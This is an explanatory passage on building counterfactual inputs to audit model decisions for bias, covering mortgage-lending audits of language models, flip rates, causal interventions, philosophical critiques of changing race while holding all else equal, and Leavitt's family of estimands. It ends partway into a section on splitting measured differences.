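# Constructing valid counterfactual inputs for auditing model decisions

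## What is a counterfactual audit?

A counterfactual audit tests whether a model's decision depends on some property of the case, such as an applicant's race. The auditor takes an input, changes only that property, and compares the model's outputs for the two versions. Auditors have applied the method to models that assess loans, screen job applicants and recommend treatment for patients. In its basic form, the auditor only needs to be able to submit inputs and read the outputs, without access to the model's internals.

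A mortgage application shows the design at its simplest. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model from early 2024, on loan decisions. Each prompt listed facts such as credit score, loan amount, property value, income and debt-to-income ratio, with the applicant's race on the last line. It asked for an approval decision (1 or 0) and an interest rate from a fixed menu. The researchers then submitted the same application with a different race. They drew 1,000 applications from the records that US lenders report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) and submitted each with two races and three credit scores, for 6,000 files in all. The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often when the applicant was listed as Black than when the applicant was listed as White, and suggested interest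 rates about 0.35 percentage points higher. Eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, all since superseded, showed similar patterns.

The *attribute* is the property under test, and the *cue* is the concrete feature that conveys it to the model. Here the two are nearly the same, because the file states the applicant's race. They differ in *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), which audited four small open models on 8,373 real mortgage files without mentioning race. The audit changed the minority share of the neighbourhood's population and the neighbourhood's income relative to the metropolitan area. The researchers matched income closely, so the versions differed mainly in minority share. Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The widest gap in denial rates, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, was 20.6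 points (54.7% against 34.0%). This result concerns neighbourhood composition, and a conclusion about race requires a further argument.

### Flip rate and average difference

Write *f* for the model's decision function. It takes an input *x*, meaning everything the model receives, and returns a score *f(x)*. Suppose the score runs from 0 to 1 and the lender approves at 0.5 or above. An original input *x* and its edited version *x′* are *paired inputs*. With *n* pairs, the two basic measures are:

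- flip rate = (number of pairs whose two decisions differ) ÷ *n*
- average difference = the sum of *f(x′)* − *f(x)* over all pairs, ÷ *n*

Five invented pairs show how the measures behave.

| File | *f(x)* | *f(x′)* | Difference | Decision on *x* | Decision on *x′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.78 | −0.03 | approve | approve |
| B | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.09 | approve | deny |
| C | 0.48 | 0.53 | +0.05 | deny | approve |
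| D | 0.70 | 0.62 | −0.08 | approve | approve |
| E | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 | deny | deny |

The decisions on files B and C flip, so the flip rate is 2/5, or 40%. The score differences add up to −0.20, so the average difference is −0.04. The approval rate is 3/5 for both versions of the files because B and C flip in opposite directions. An auditor who reported only approval rates would therefore miss both flips, and the flip rate alone wouldn't show whom they hurt. The average score difference also includes changes like the one in file D, which are too small to alter the decision on that file but might alter it on a file nearer the threshold.

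The same split appears in real audits. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) built 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a typically Black or a typically white name. Google's Gemma-3-12B decided 22 pairs differently, a flip rate of about 1.5%. It approved only the white name in 12 of those pairs and only the Black name in 10, so the approval rates differed by 0.13 percentage points. Auditors commonly judge such counts with McNemar's test, which uses only the flipped pairs and gives the probability of an imbalance at least this large if both directions were equally likely. For 12 against 10 the p-value is 0.83, which is no evidence that the flips favor either group.

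An auditor also has to choose which output to compare. Agarwal and colleagues asked their models for a decision and the reasons for each denial. Comparing decisions alone would have shown little disparity in Mistral-7B, which denied the two versions of a file at almost the same rate. But among the Hispanic-neighbourhood files in New York that it denied in both versions, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the minority version and 2.56 for the white one. It cited the catch-all reason "Other" in 51.3% of the minority-version denials and 7.7% of the white-version denials.

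### Why auditors edit inputs

Comparing past decisions across groups would take less work than a counterfactual audit, but the groups can differ in other ways that affect the decisions. Agarwal and colleagues cite 2023 HMDA figures showing that lenders denied 16.6% of Black applicants for a standard home-purchase loan and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential application data and found that minority applicants tended to have significantly lower credit scores and to borrow more against what they owned. Risk factors visible in those data explained most of the disparity in denials. The analysis suggested that risk factors missing from the data explained at least part of the remaining gap of one or two percentage points.

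A comparison of group averages is only as reliable as the list of features the analyst can adjust for, and nobody can be sure that list is complete. An auditor can avoid this problem with a model by submitting the same file twice in separate sessions, because nothing outside the input can affect the output. A loan officer would remember the first application when judging it again. Bowen and colleagues cleared the model's memory between requests and compared each loan with itself, so nothing unrecorded about the borrower could explain the difference.

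The audit is more precise but measures something narrower. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) notes that a flip captures influence within the model, not causation in the real world. A model that makes the same decision for both inputs in every pair may still approve one group far less often because it weighs income and the groups' incomes differ.

### Audits and counterfactual explanations

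The word "counterfactual" has a second use in this field, and the two are easy to confuse. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that a person refused a loan should receive a statement of this form: your income was £30,000, and had it been £45,000 you would have got the loan. To produce one, a program holds the model fixed and searches for the input *x′* that minimises

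λ(*f(x′)* − *y′*)² + *d(x, x′)*

where *y′* is the outcome the person wanted and *d* measures how far *x′* lies from the original *x*. The program raises the weight λ until the model's output comes close enough to *y′*. What remains is roughly the smallest change that yields the wanted outcome, and it may involve any feature.

In a counterfactual audit, the auditor chooses a change to the input and observes whether the outcome changes. A counterfactual explanation starts with the required change in outcome and searches for an edit that produces it. A high flip rate can therefore be a good result in the explanation literature and a bad one in the audit literature. *iFlip* (2026), for example, uses language models to write counterfactual texts and scores its method by how often those texts flip a classifier's label.

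A counterfactual explanation can't replace an audit. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score, using data known to produce classifiers biased against Black students. They then searched for the smallest changes that would give each of five students an average predicted grade. For the Black students, the changes included changing their race to white. For the white students, only the exam score changed, although the network used race for them as well. An explanation that changes race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but the absence of such a change isn't evidence that race had no effect, because the search stops at the nearest solution and can miss other dependencies.

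### Interventions and causal models

The instruction to change an attribute and leave the rest of the input alone is incomplete if the rest depends on that attribute. Causal modelling provides terms for describing such dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces the field to the biologist and statistician Sewall Wright in 1921 and lists Judea Pearl's work among its main influences.

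*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) uses Pearl's definition of a *structural causal model*, which has three parts: unobserved background variables *U*, observed variables *V*, and one equation for each observed variable that gives its value from its causes. An *intervention* replaces the equation for one variable with a chosen value, as an experimenter does when assigning a treatment by coin toss, and leaves every other equation unchanged.

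Suppose, purely for illustration, that in some labour market

salary = 50,000 − 10,000 × *A* + *u*

where *A* is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and *u* stands for everything else that bears on pay. A woman earns 38,000. What would she have earned as a man? The calculation has three steps:

1. *Abduction*: infer the background conditions from what is known. Here 38,000 = 40,000 + *u*, so *u* = −2,000.
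2. *Action*: intervene on the attribute by setting *A* to 0.
3. *Prediction*: recompute whatever depends on the attribute, keeping the inferred background. Her salary becomes 50,000 − 2,000 = 48,000.

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, apply these steps to a loan application. A bank's model rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048. Under their causal model, her male counterpart has a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. An auditor can therefore compare her with a man who has the same finances or with a man who has the finances she would have had if she were male. Alvarez and Ruggieri call the first manipulation *ceteris paribus* (all else equal) and the second *mutatis mutandis* (changing what needs to be changed).

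The choice of comparison can change the audit's result. The bank's model in this example does not take gender as an input, so the all-else-equal edit changes none of its inputs and the difference is zero by construction. The other comparison may still show a large difference. Kusner and colleagues give an example from car insurance in which aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of a certain race buy red cars more often too, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour therefore charges them more without good reason, even though it never records race. Kusner and colleagues call a prediction *counterfactually fair* if its distribution would be the same had the person belonged to another group, with every consequence of that membership recomputed. The insurer's price does not meet this definition.

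All three mortgage audits above hold everything else equal. This has a practical advantage over a *mutatis mutandis* comparison, which needs the equations. Such a comparison also usually assumes that no hidden factor influences several variables at once, which Alvarez and Ruggieri concede is hard to test. Researchers disagree about which features an auditor may legitimately hold fixed. Whatever the answer, an auditor needs to state the *estimand*, the exact quantity the audit is meant to measure, before choosing a method.

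### Why one run per input is not enough

The definitions so far treat *f* as a function that always returns the same output for the same input. But a language model in ordinary use assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software draws one at random, so two runs on the same file can produce different decisions.

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's decisions change between runs on identical inputs. They ran a clinical agent, a model that works through triage, tests and prescriptions in sequence, ten times on each of sixteen invented patients. Two runs on the same patient disagreed on a given decision 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs, for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5%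 to 23.7%. They call this rate the *instability floor*. An audit that compares one run of *x* with one run of *x′* will find flips at about this rate even if the attribute has no effect.

A real effect can be hard to detect because it may raise the flip rate only slightly above the floor, the rate at which two runs on the same input disagree. Let *p* be the probability of approval for the original and *p′* for the edited version. With one run of each, the chance of a flip is *p*(1 − *p′*) + *p′*(1 − *p*), which equals the average of the two versions' floors plus (*p′* − *p*)². If *p* = 0.5 and *p′* = 0.6, the floors are 50% and 48%, and the expected flip rate is 50%. The effect adds only one percentage point to the flip rate, although the approval rates differ by ten. A flip rate no higher than the floor therefore doesn't prove that the model is fair.

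In a small pilot by the same researchers, labelling the patient a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, flipped 6 of 24 decisions. On its own that looks like a finding. Re-running the cases with the original label flipped 5 of 24. (The researchers had also reworded one prompt in the reference runs, which affected both counts. That is an *off-target change*, a difference between paired inputs that the auditor did not intend.)

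How many times an auditor needs to run each version of a file depends on the claim. The auditor has to run both versions many times to show that the attribute changed the decision on one file. A single run of each version can be enough to show that the attribute pushes decisions in one direction across many files, provided the auditor applies a signed test such as McNemar's, because random flips are equally likely in either direction.

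Auditors often try to avoid the problem by setting the model's *temperature* to zero, which makes it always choose the most likely word. This helps but isn't always enough. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that it removed all disagreement in three of four models on their own machine, but a model they accessed through a commercial service still gave conflicting answers in 22 of 960 comparisons. Setting the temperature to zero also changes what the audit measures. If the deployed system samples its answers, a shift in a decision's probability from 49% to 51% barely changes its behavior, but at temperature zero the same shift flips the decision every time.

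Hardware can also change a model's decisions. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reports that a faster, less precise number format flipped some of a language model's decisions, and that which ones flipped depended on the type of graphics processor. Of all the decisions that flipped on either of two processor types, only 38% flipped on both. Repeated runs don't reveal all instability. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), re-running a bias audit with a new random shuffle changed 0.52% of 1.19 million decisions, whereas reversing the order of the answer options flipped between 38% and 73% on some models. If the layout differs between *x* and *x′*, an auditor may mistake its effect for that of the intended change.

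### Three ways to make the change

In the mortgage audits, the edit was simple: auditors changed a word or number in a labelled field. Cover letters, photographs and recorded conversations have no such field, so auditors use three main methods to change the attribute.

People can make the edit by hand or with a written rule, such as a script that swaps the name at the top of an application. This follows field experiments in which economists sent employers matching résumés under different names.

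A generative model can produce the edited version. For example, a language model can rewrite the letter as if someone else had written it, or an image generator can redraw the face. The result, called a *generative counterfactual*, can express attributes that no single word conveys, but it may also change more than the auditor asked for.

The auditor can also leave the input alone and change the model's internal numerical state while it runs, which researchers call *activation steering*. This requires access to the model's internals, and its results can differ sharply from those of editing the input. Tripathy and Buckmann found no net gap when they swapped names. They then computed the average difference between Gemma's internal states for Black and white names and added a multiple of it to the states for 32 approved applicants with white names. At the highest strength, steering the model's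 middle layers turned nearly all 32 approvals into denials.

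## Is "change one attribute and hold the rest fixed" a well-defined request?

Bowen and colleagues could change a mortgage applicant's race without changing the rest of the file because race had its own line. Many attributes have no such line because they consist in other features. The sentiment of a film review, for example, consists in its words. An auditor cannot make the review "A delight from start to finish" negative and keep everything else fixed if "everything else" includes every word.

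The request makes sense under a different description of the input. Suppose the auditor describes the review by its sentiment, its length and the film it discusses. "A bore from start to finish" then differs from the original in sentiment but matches it in length and film. What counts as "the rest" depends on the chosen description, and if that description lists both an attribute and the features that make it up, the auditor can't change the attribute while holding the rest fixed.

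If an attribute *A* is a function of lower-level features *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ, then changing *A* requires changing at least one *w*. Usually many different edits would produce the same change in *A*. "Bore", "chore" and "disgrace" all turn the review negative, but a model may react to each differently. The auditor therefore has to decide which features to let vary and which of the possible edits to make.

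The problem can arise even when two descriptions contain the same information. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court considered the case of a gay man fired for his sexual orientation. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the judges disagreed about the right comparison. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, while the dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired.

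| | Sex | Attracted to | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee | man | men | same-sex |
| Majority's comparison | woman | men | opposite-sex |
| Dissenters' comparison | woman | women | same-sex |

Any two columns determine the third, so changing a person's sex also changes one of the other two. Both sides changed the person's sex, but each held a different column fixed, and they got opposite answers. An auditor faces the same choice when a man's application mentions his husband. To change the applicant to a woman, the auditor must either keep the husband or replace him with a wife.

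### The constructivist critique

US courts have also applied the all-else-equal test to race. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, the court asked whether a worker of another race would have been treated the same way if "everything else had been the same". Judea Pearl cites the ruling in support of his causal account of discrimination (Phenomenal World, 2019).

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that changing race while holding everything else fixed is the wrong model of discrimination. An older objection was that nobody can change a driver's race at the moment of a police stop. Kohler-Hausmann sets it aside, since researchers can send out two testers or two résumés instead. The paper's objection rests on a *constructivist* view of race, in which racial categories are products of history, such as slavery and segregation, and consist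 of social relations and meanings attached to certain visible or cultural markers. On this view, a marker of race affects what the other facts in a file mean.

A researcher who wants a Black and a white applicant to have equal schooling could give both a high school diploma. But segregation and neglect have left schools in Black and white neighbourhoods of most large US cities with different average quality, so an employer may interpret the same diploma differently for each applicant. If the researcher names the same mostly white school for both, it is unclear what an employer will assume about a Black student there. An integrated school is an unusual credential in a city that has few of them. The researcher could match test scores instead, but these measure abilities that depend on the environments in which people grew up. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that no way of presenting credentials is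 race-neutral, and that each solution relies on a judgement about what would make the applicants equal.

Kohler-Hausmann still accepts that audit studies can reveal discrimination, but for a different reason: most people believe that applicants with these credentials deserve the same treatment. Calling an act discriminatory both describes and condemns it, so an auditor who does so needs an account of the category and a moral view about how its members should be treated.

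In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) turn the critique into an objection to causal models. Intervening on one variable makes sense only if each equation in the model represents a mechanism that could change while the others stayed the same, a property called *modularity*.

Their main example is graduate admission to Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments because women applied more often to the competitive ones. Pearl's diagram of the case corresponds to two equations:

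- department = *f*(sex)
- admission = *g*(sex, department)

To find the direct effect of sex, the analyst imagines everyone applying to mathematics and compares admissions when every form says "male" with admissions when every form says "female". Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in society. The diagram treats that association as a separate effect of sex, which an analyst could remove without changing the meaning of sex or its other effects.

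They explain the objection through religion. Sunday Mass and belief in the resurrection are part of what Catholicism is, not effects of being Catholic the way a broken window is an effect of a thrown rock. A cause comes before its effect, whereas the parts of a thing exist together with it. Removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule doesn't show how water behaves with less hydrogen, because what remains is no longer water.

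They also concede that it is easy to tell a decision-maker that a candidate is Catholic but doesn't attend Mass, and to record the response. They deny only that the result measures the effect of Catholicism apart from Mass, because Mass is still a Catholic practice whatever this candidate does. An auditor can likewise edit a file in almost any way and the model will return an output, so the dispute is about what the difference between the outputs for the original and edited files measures.

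Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman (2020) make a parallel argument about sex. Their example, reported by Mossé and colleagues, is Oona, whose parents don't let her watch *Game of Thrones* "because she is a child". This explanation relies on the norms people attach to childhood, because without them Oona's age wouldn't explain the rule.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that anyone who supposes that a person had a different race must first specify what race is. They add that a test which looks for the most similar possible case has no fixed standard of similarity. For example, "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" sounds true, but a crude ranking by similarity would make it false, because a world in which the button failed is much more like ours than a world after a nuclear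 war. Similarly, the sentence "if Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission" doesn't determine which alternative Nora is closest to the actual one. They propose ten questions for designers to answer first, including whom they consulted about the category and what justifies changing a person's race while keeping almost everything else fixed.

Kasirzadeh and Smart also suggest that only a biological view of race may be compatible with these counterfactuals. This goes too far, because several proposals combine a constructivist view with counterfactual tests. *Causal Agnosticism about Race* argues more modestly that race often fails the conditions for inferring that something is a cause, and that it is therefore reasonable to withhold judgement on whether race is one.

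### Varying one component, or the perception

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, accept that race is constructed but argue that researchers can separate it into parts. These "sticks" include skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status, according to a summary quoted in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox* (Wasow, 2015). A researcher can expose people to one racial cue, or study members of one group who differ in a single element. An auditor using this approach changes the neighbourhood and reports an effect of neighbourhood, as Agarwal and colleagues did with mortgage files.

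Kohler-Hausmann objects that the metaphor of race as a bundle of sticks assumes each stick keeps its effects after someone changes the bundle. Mossé and colleagues answer that the size of the change matters. If researchers flooded a city's job market with résumés from applicants named Jamal, recruiters might revise their idea of who has that name, but an ordinary audit is too small for that. This answer is even stronger for a model, because an audit cannot alter what the model associates with a name if its weights stay fixed and each file gets a separate session. A neighbourhood may still count differently in a file marked Black than in one marked white, but the auditor can measure that by varying the neighbourhood in both. Even then, the effect of one stick is not the effect of race.

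Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, move the question from a person's actual traits to other people's perceptions of them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view in causal inference. It suits models well, since a model receives only the applicant's file. But Mossé and colleagues point out that the same problem arises with perceptions. If perceiving someone as Black is inseparable from how one perceives that person's name and education, then perceived race is no easier to isolate than race. A first name, for instance, may also suggest income or schooling.

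### Models at two levels

Mossé and colleagues think the dispute rests on a shared assumption that all the variables belong in one causal model. To interpret a résumé audit, such a model needs variables for race, name and callback. But if names partly make up race, nobody can intervene on race without also intervening on names, so the model is not modular. The critics conclude that causal models cannot represent discrimination.

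The proposed solution, *causal abstraction*, uses two models of the same situation. Suppose a trainer has taught a bird to peck at anything red. In a detailed model, the exact shade of an object causes pecking, while in a coarser model its colour does. If one model contained both variables, it would imply that someone could turn an object from red to blue while keeping it crimson. Putting them in separate models avoids this contradiction. A mapping called an *alignment* connects the models by assigning crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue.

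The alignment is *causally consistent* if changing the detailed model and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating first and then making the corresponding change. For example, the bird should stop pecking whether we change crimson to cyan and then translate, or translate first and then change red to blue. The alignment would fail this test if the bird pecked only at crimson, because changing crimson to cyan would stop the pecking but changing scarlet to cyan would make no difference.

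On this account, race is a coarse variable made up of more detailed ones, which can include appearance, ancestry, names and schooling. Intervening on race means changing enough of these to change the race they constitute. This doesn't require imagining that race changes on its own, and modularity has to hold only within each model.

An auditor can also use this account to check whether a model responds to sentiment as such. If it does, "bore", "chore" and "disgrace" should all move its decision by about the same amount. If only "disgrace" moves it, the auditor has found an effect of that word or its harshness. For race, Mossé and colleagues compare changing "Greg" to "Jamal" with changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university. They call an alignment approximately consistent when the average effect of the different edits is close to almost all of the individual effects. For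 example, if three edits that each change the apparent race lower a model's approval rate by 5, 6 and 5 points, the average of 5.3 is close to every effect. Effects of 0, 1 and 15 points have the same average, but none of them is close to it.

Whether race passes this check across many settings is an open empirical question, as Mossé and colleagues say. If it fails, a single figure for "the effect of race" would not show which edits mattered, though the model could still be discriminating.

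Their framework also distinguishes what an attribute is made of from what an audit holds fixed, two decisions that auditors easily confuse. If a man and a woman attend job interviews with the same résumé, both wearing skirts and makeup, the audit holds clothing fixed. But clothing norms are part of gender, so the audit compares a woman who conforms to them with a man who doesn't. A researcher may want that comparison, but finding no difference would not show that the employer treats men and women alike in general. That conclusion would require every morally relevant comparison to show no difference.

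The example of Oona raises two questions. The first is whether her parents would let her watch if she were an adult, given all the ways that would change how they treat her. The second is whether they would let her watch if the norms of childhood were different. Mossé and colleagues argue that both questions are causal, and that the second captures what the critics had presented as an alternative to causal explanation. An auditor who edits a file can investigate only questions of the first kind, because the edit doesn't change society's norms or any associations a model has learned from them.

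### Changing earlier conditions

A *backtracking counterfactual* keeps every equation of the causal model and supposes that the background conditions were different. It does not intervene on the attribute, so it does not require modularity. Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) apply backtracking counterfactuals to fairness in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, using a formal account that von Kügelgen and colleagues published in 2023.

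In the earlier equation, salary = 50,000 − 10,000 × *A* + *u*, changing *A* from 1 to 0 by intervention raised the woman's salary from 38,000 to 48,000. A backtracking counterfactual instead keeps *A* at 1 and explains a salary of 48,000 by a different *u*. Her *u* would have to be 8,000 instead of −2,000, which means she would need background conditions worth 10,000 more than her own to earn what a man with her present conditions earns.

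Bynum and colleagues use a similar comparison for hiring. Suppose an employer makes an offer to anyone who belongs to the majority group or has the right qualifications, so that only minority applicants need the qualifications. They define a person's *opportunity* as the circumstances under which that person could receive a given outcome, and *effort* as the distance between those circumstances and the person's present ones. Both can differ between groups, and neither requires imagining a change in anyone's group.

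Like a counterfactual explanation, the method starts from an outcome, but it passes every change through a causal model, so the analyst still needs that model's equations. The analyst must also state which circumstances a person could change and how likely each alternative is. Bynum and colleagues note that a measure of qualifications may partly reflect access to resources, in which case it already contains some of the inequality under study. The method also doesn't show how the audited model treats a given change of race, because it examines what each person would need instead.

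### Leavitt's family of effects

Critics and defenders of single-cue studies have mostly agreed that a counterfactual effect of race must hold all else equal. Leavitt (2026) rejects this premise in *Which Effect of Race?*. A study of discrimination against Muslims in France shows how the premise can lead researchers to leave out the people whom public debate is about. To isolate religion, the researchers sent employers applications from people of Senegalese origin and varied only the religion. French public debate, however, concerns Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin.

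Let *z* be the group that a file states, coded 1 or 0, and let *v* be the list of its other features. Write *y*(*z*, *v*) for the decision-maker's response to that file. Leavitt defines an effect of race as any difference of the form

*y*(1, *v*) − *y*(0, *v′*)

Whether the lists *v* and *v′* are the same or different, the contrast is causal, because the same decision-maker could have received either file.

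Leavitt's estimands combine many such differences into one number. For a single decision-maker, the two extreme choices are:

- all-else-equal effect = the sum over *v* of [*y*(1, *v*) − *y*(0, *v*)] × *ρ*(*v*)
- within-group effect = the sum over *v* of *y*(1, *v*) × *q*₁(*v*), minus the sum over *v* of *y*(0, *v*) × *q*₀(*v*)

Here *ρ* is one set of weights for both groups, and *q*₁ and *q*₀ are the distributions of the other features within each group. Leavitt, who writes about race, calls the latter quantity the within-race effect.

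An invented charging example shows how much they can differ. A prosecutor charges 60% of people arrested in neighbourhood A and 40% of those arrested in neighbourhood B, regardless of group. Police make 80% of their group 1 arrests in A, and 20% of their group 0 arrests there.

| | Charged in A | Charged in B | Share arrested in A | Overall charge rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60% | 40% | 80% | 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56% |
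| Group 0 | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 44% |

The difference is zero within each neighbourhood, so the all-else-equal effect is zero however the neighbourhoods are weighted. The within-group effect is 56 − 44 = 12 percentage points.

Now suppose the prosecutor charges 65% of group 1 in A and everything else stays the same. The within-group effect rises to 16 points. The all-else-equal effect has no single value either, because it depends on how the auditor weights the neighbourhoods. It is 2.5 points with equal weights and 4 points if A gets 80% of the weight.

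Mixed effects lie between the extremes, holding some features fixed and letting others vary with the group. Leavitt gives an example from health care, where an influential US definition counts a difference in treatment as a disparity unless it reflects factors such as patients' clinical needs or preferences. Researchers who apply this definition hold health status fixed and let income follow each group's distribution.

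Many researchers would call a neighbourhood that varies with race a confounder. Leavitt argues that this word covers two separate things. The first is differences among decision-makers, which will contaminate the result unless they all have the same chance of receiving each kind of file. The second is dependence between race and the other features in the files. Removing that dependence does not make the inference more valid; it only selects the all-else-equal effect. A researcher who has average responses for every combination of features can calculate any effect in the family by changing the weights.

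An audit of a single model easily meets the requirement about decision-makers, since the same model processes every file. The within-group effect is a causal contrast between files, but if *v* includes everything else the model receives and the weights match the real population, it equals a familiar group disparity, the gap between the groups' decision rates. With human prosecutors, the effect and the gap could differ, because different prosecutors may handle different groups' cases.

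All of this assumes that the file states the attribute and that the auditor can set the other features. Leavitt calls this the *exposure regime*. In the *perception regime*, the auditor controls only a cue, such as a name, and the decision-maker infers race and perhaps other things from it. Leavitt estimates the average effect of perceived race, among cases where the cue changes it, by dividing the cue's effect on the decision by its effect on perceived race. If swapping names lowered the approval rate by 3 percentage points and changed the perceived race in 60% of cases, the effect among those cases would be 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 percentage points.

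The division is valid only under two conditions. The name must never shift perceived race in the opposite direction from the one intended, and when it leaves perceived race unchanged, it must also leave unchanged every other perception that affects the decision. The 5 points would be an all-else-equal effect only if the name changed perceived race and nothing else. Otherwise, they also include the effects of whatever else the name suggested.

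### One experiment, two answers

Leavitt applies the framework to an experiment by Zárate and colleagues (2024) on whether Hispanic voters prefer Hispanic candidates. Hispanic adults in the United States listened to a speech by a fictional politician, either "Josh Martin, who is White" or "Josué Martínez, who is Latino". The speech was either entirely in English or included two sentences of Spanish, spoken with an American or a native accent. The same voice actor recorded every version. Listeners rated the candidate on a scale from 0 to 1.

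Leavitt bases the weights on the 126 US House candidates who aired Spanish-language advertisements between 2010 and 2018, so the comparison covers only the two Spanish versions of the speech.

| | American accent | Native accent |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, Anglo candidate | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Average rating, Hispanic candidate | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Share of Anglo campaigners | 96% | 4% |
| Share of Hispanic campaigners | 17% | 83% |

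The all-else-equal effect is −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.03), and the within-group effect is 0.10 (0.04 to 0.15). Only the within-group effect differs detectably from zero. It is the difference between a Hispanic candidate who usually has a native accent (about 0.60) and an Anglo candidate who almost never does (about 0.50).

Leavitt concludes that Hispanic voters reward Hispanic candidates for being Hispanic in the way such candidates usually are. The same ratings can be described more simply as a preference for native Spanish from anyone, because the Anglo candidate gained just as much from speaking it. They show a preference for Hispanic candidates only if language is part of what "Hispanic" means.

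In the perception regime, the name and label changed most listeners' perception of the candidate's ethnicity when the speech was in English, and perceiving the candidate as Hispanic raised the rating by 0.14. In both Spanish versions, this effect on the rating was indistinguishable from zero. The accent also changed perceptions, as 35% of listeners took the Anglo candidate to be Hispanic in the native Spanish version, compared with 8% in the English version. An auditor who adds a second cue to an input can therefore weaken the effect of the first.

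### What choosing an estimand settles

Leavitt's argument answers Kohler-Hausmann's claim that racial discrimination cannot be a treatment effect because race cannot be an isolated treatment. That inference fails if a treatment effect need not isolate anything. People who disagree about what race is can also use the same evidence. In the charging example, they could agree on all four charge rates and disagree only about the weights.

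The disagreement about the weights is still substantial. A defender of the prosecutor can say that the charges depended on where each arrest took place, not on group membership. A critic can reply that police arrested members of group 1 in neighbourhood A so often that charging by neighbourhood is a way of charging by group. Both have the arithmetic right, but they disagree about whether the place of arrest is a fair ground for charging someone, which charge rates cannot settle. Leavitt offers considerations for the choice but does not take a side. Kohler-Hausmann had already argued that debates about what to control for are debates about fair grounds for decisions. Leavitt largely agrees, but treats the moral question as part of choosing the estimand, not of measuring it.

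The objection about diplomas still applies in a different form, since a decision-maker may draw different conclusions from the same line about schooling in two files. Under Leavitt's exposure regime, the lines count as equal because their text is the same. Under the perception regime, they can differ, but the auditor cannot choose what the cue changes. How much a given model infers from a name or a diploma then has to be measured.

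Leavitt's family of effects also depends on being able to pair either group with any list of other features. Leavitt justifies this by saying that descent, real or presumed, determines racial membership, so a white person arrested in a mostly Black neighbourhood is unusual but still white. Some constructivists would object, since they consider social position part of what makes up a person's race. The justification fails for sentiment because a positive review can't consist of a negative review's words, and no choice of weights will help. The auditor has to change the description, for example by listing topic and length in *v* and leaving out the words.

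Some pairings of group and feature are rare even when all are possible. When two groups' features barely overlap, an all-else-equal audit can either use only the few profiles common in both groups or include profiles that are unusual for one of them. Leavitt's common weights give native-accented Spanish 52% of the weight for the Anglo candidate, although only 4% of the Anglo campaigners spoke that way. In a model audit, such unusual profiles are the least likely to have appeared in the model's training data.

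## How can an unnatural input give the wrong verdict?

An auditor who has chosen an estimand still has to produce inputs that match it. An edit can fail to do this by leaving the attribute unchanged, changing something else as well, or producing an input unlike any the model normally receives.

All of these failures can occur in a single medical record. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares decisions by people and language models on clinical cases. It swaps the patient's gender by giving each text to Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta, with an instruction to make "no other changes". If Llama changes every "he" to "she" but leaves "Mr Lee", the audited model may still treat the patient as a man. If Llama also replaces "complains of chest pain" with "reports chest pain", the two versions differ in tone as well as gender. Even a flawless swap in a note about prostate cancer produces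 a woman with prostate cancer, a kind of patient who is rare or absent in the audited model's training data. The dataset avoids such patients by leaving out cases that mention gendered conditions, gender-relevant organs or pregnancy. No instruction can guarantee a complete swap or an unchanged tone, so someone has to compare the texts.

An input is *off-distribution* if it is unlike those the model receives in training or normal use. It may describe an unusual case or contain an *edit artifact*, a trace of the editing process such as a language model's smooth phrasing or a blurred edge around a redrawn face.

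### Splitting the measured difference

An auditor can write the average difference between paired inputs as a sum:

measured difference = attribute effect + off-target effect + artifact effect

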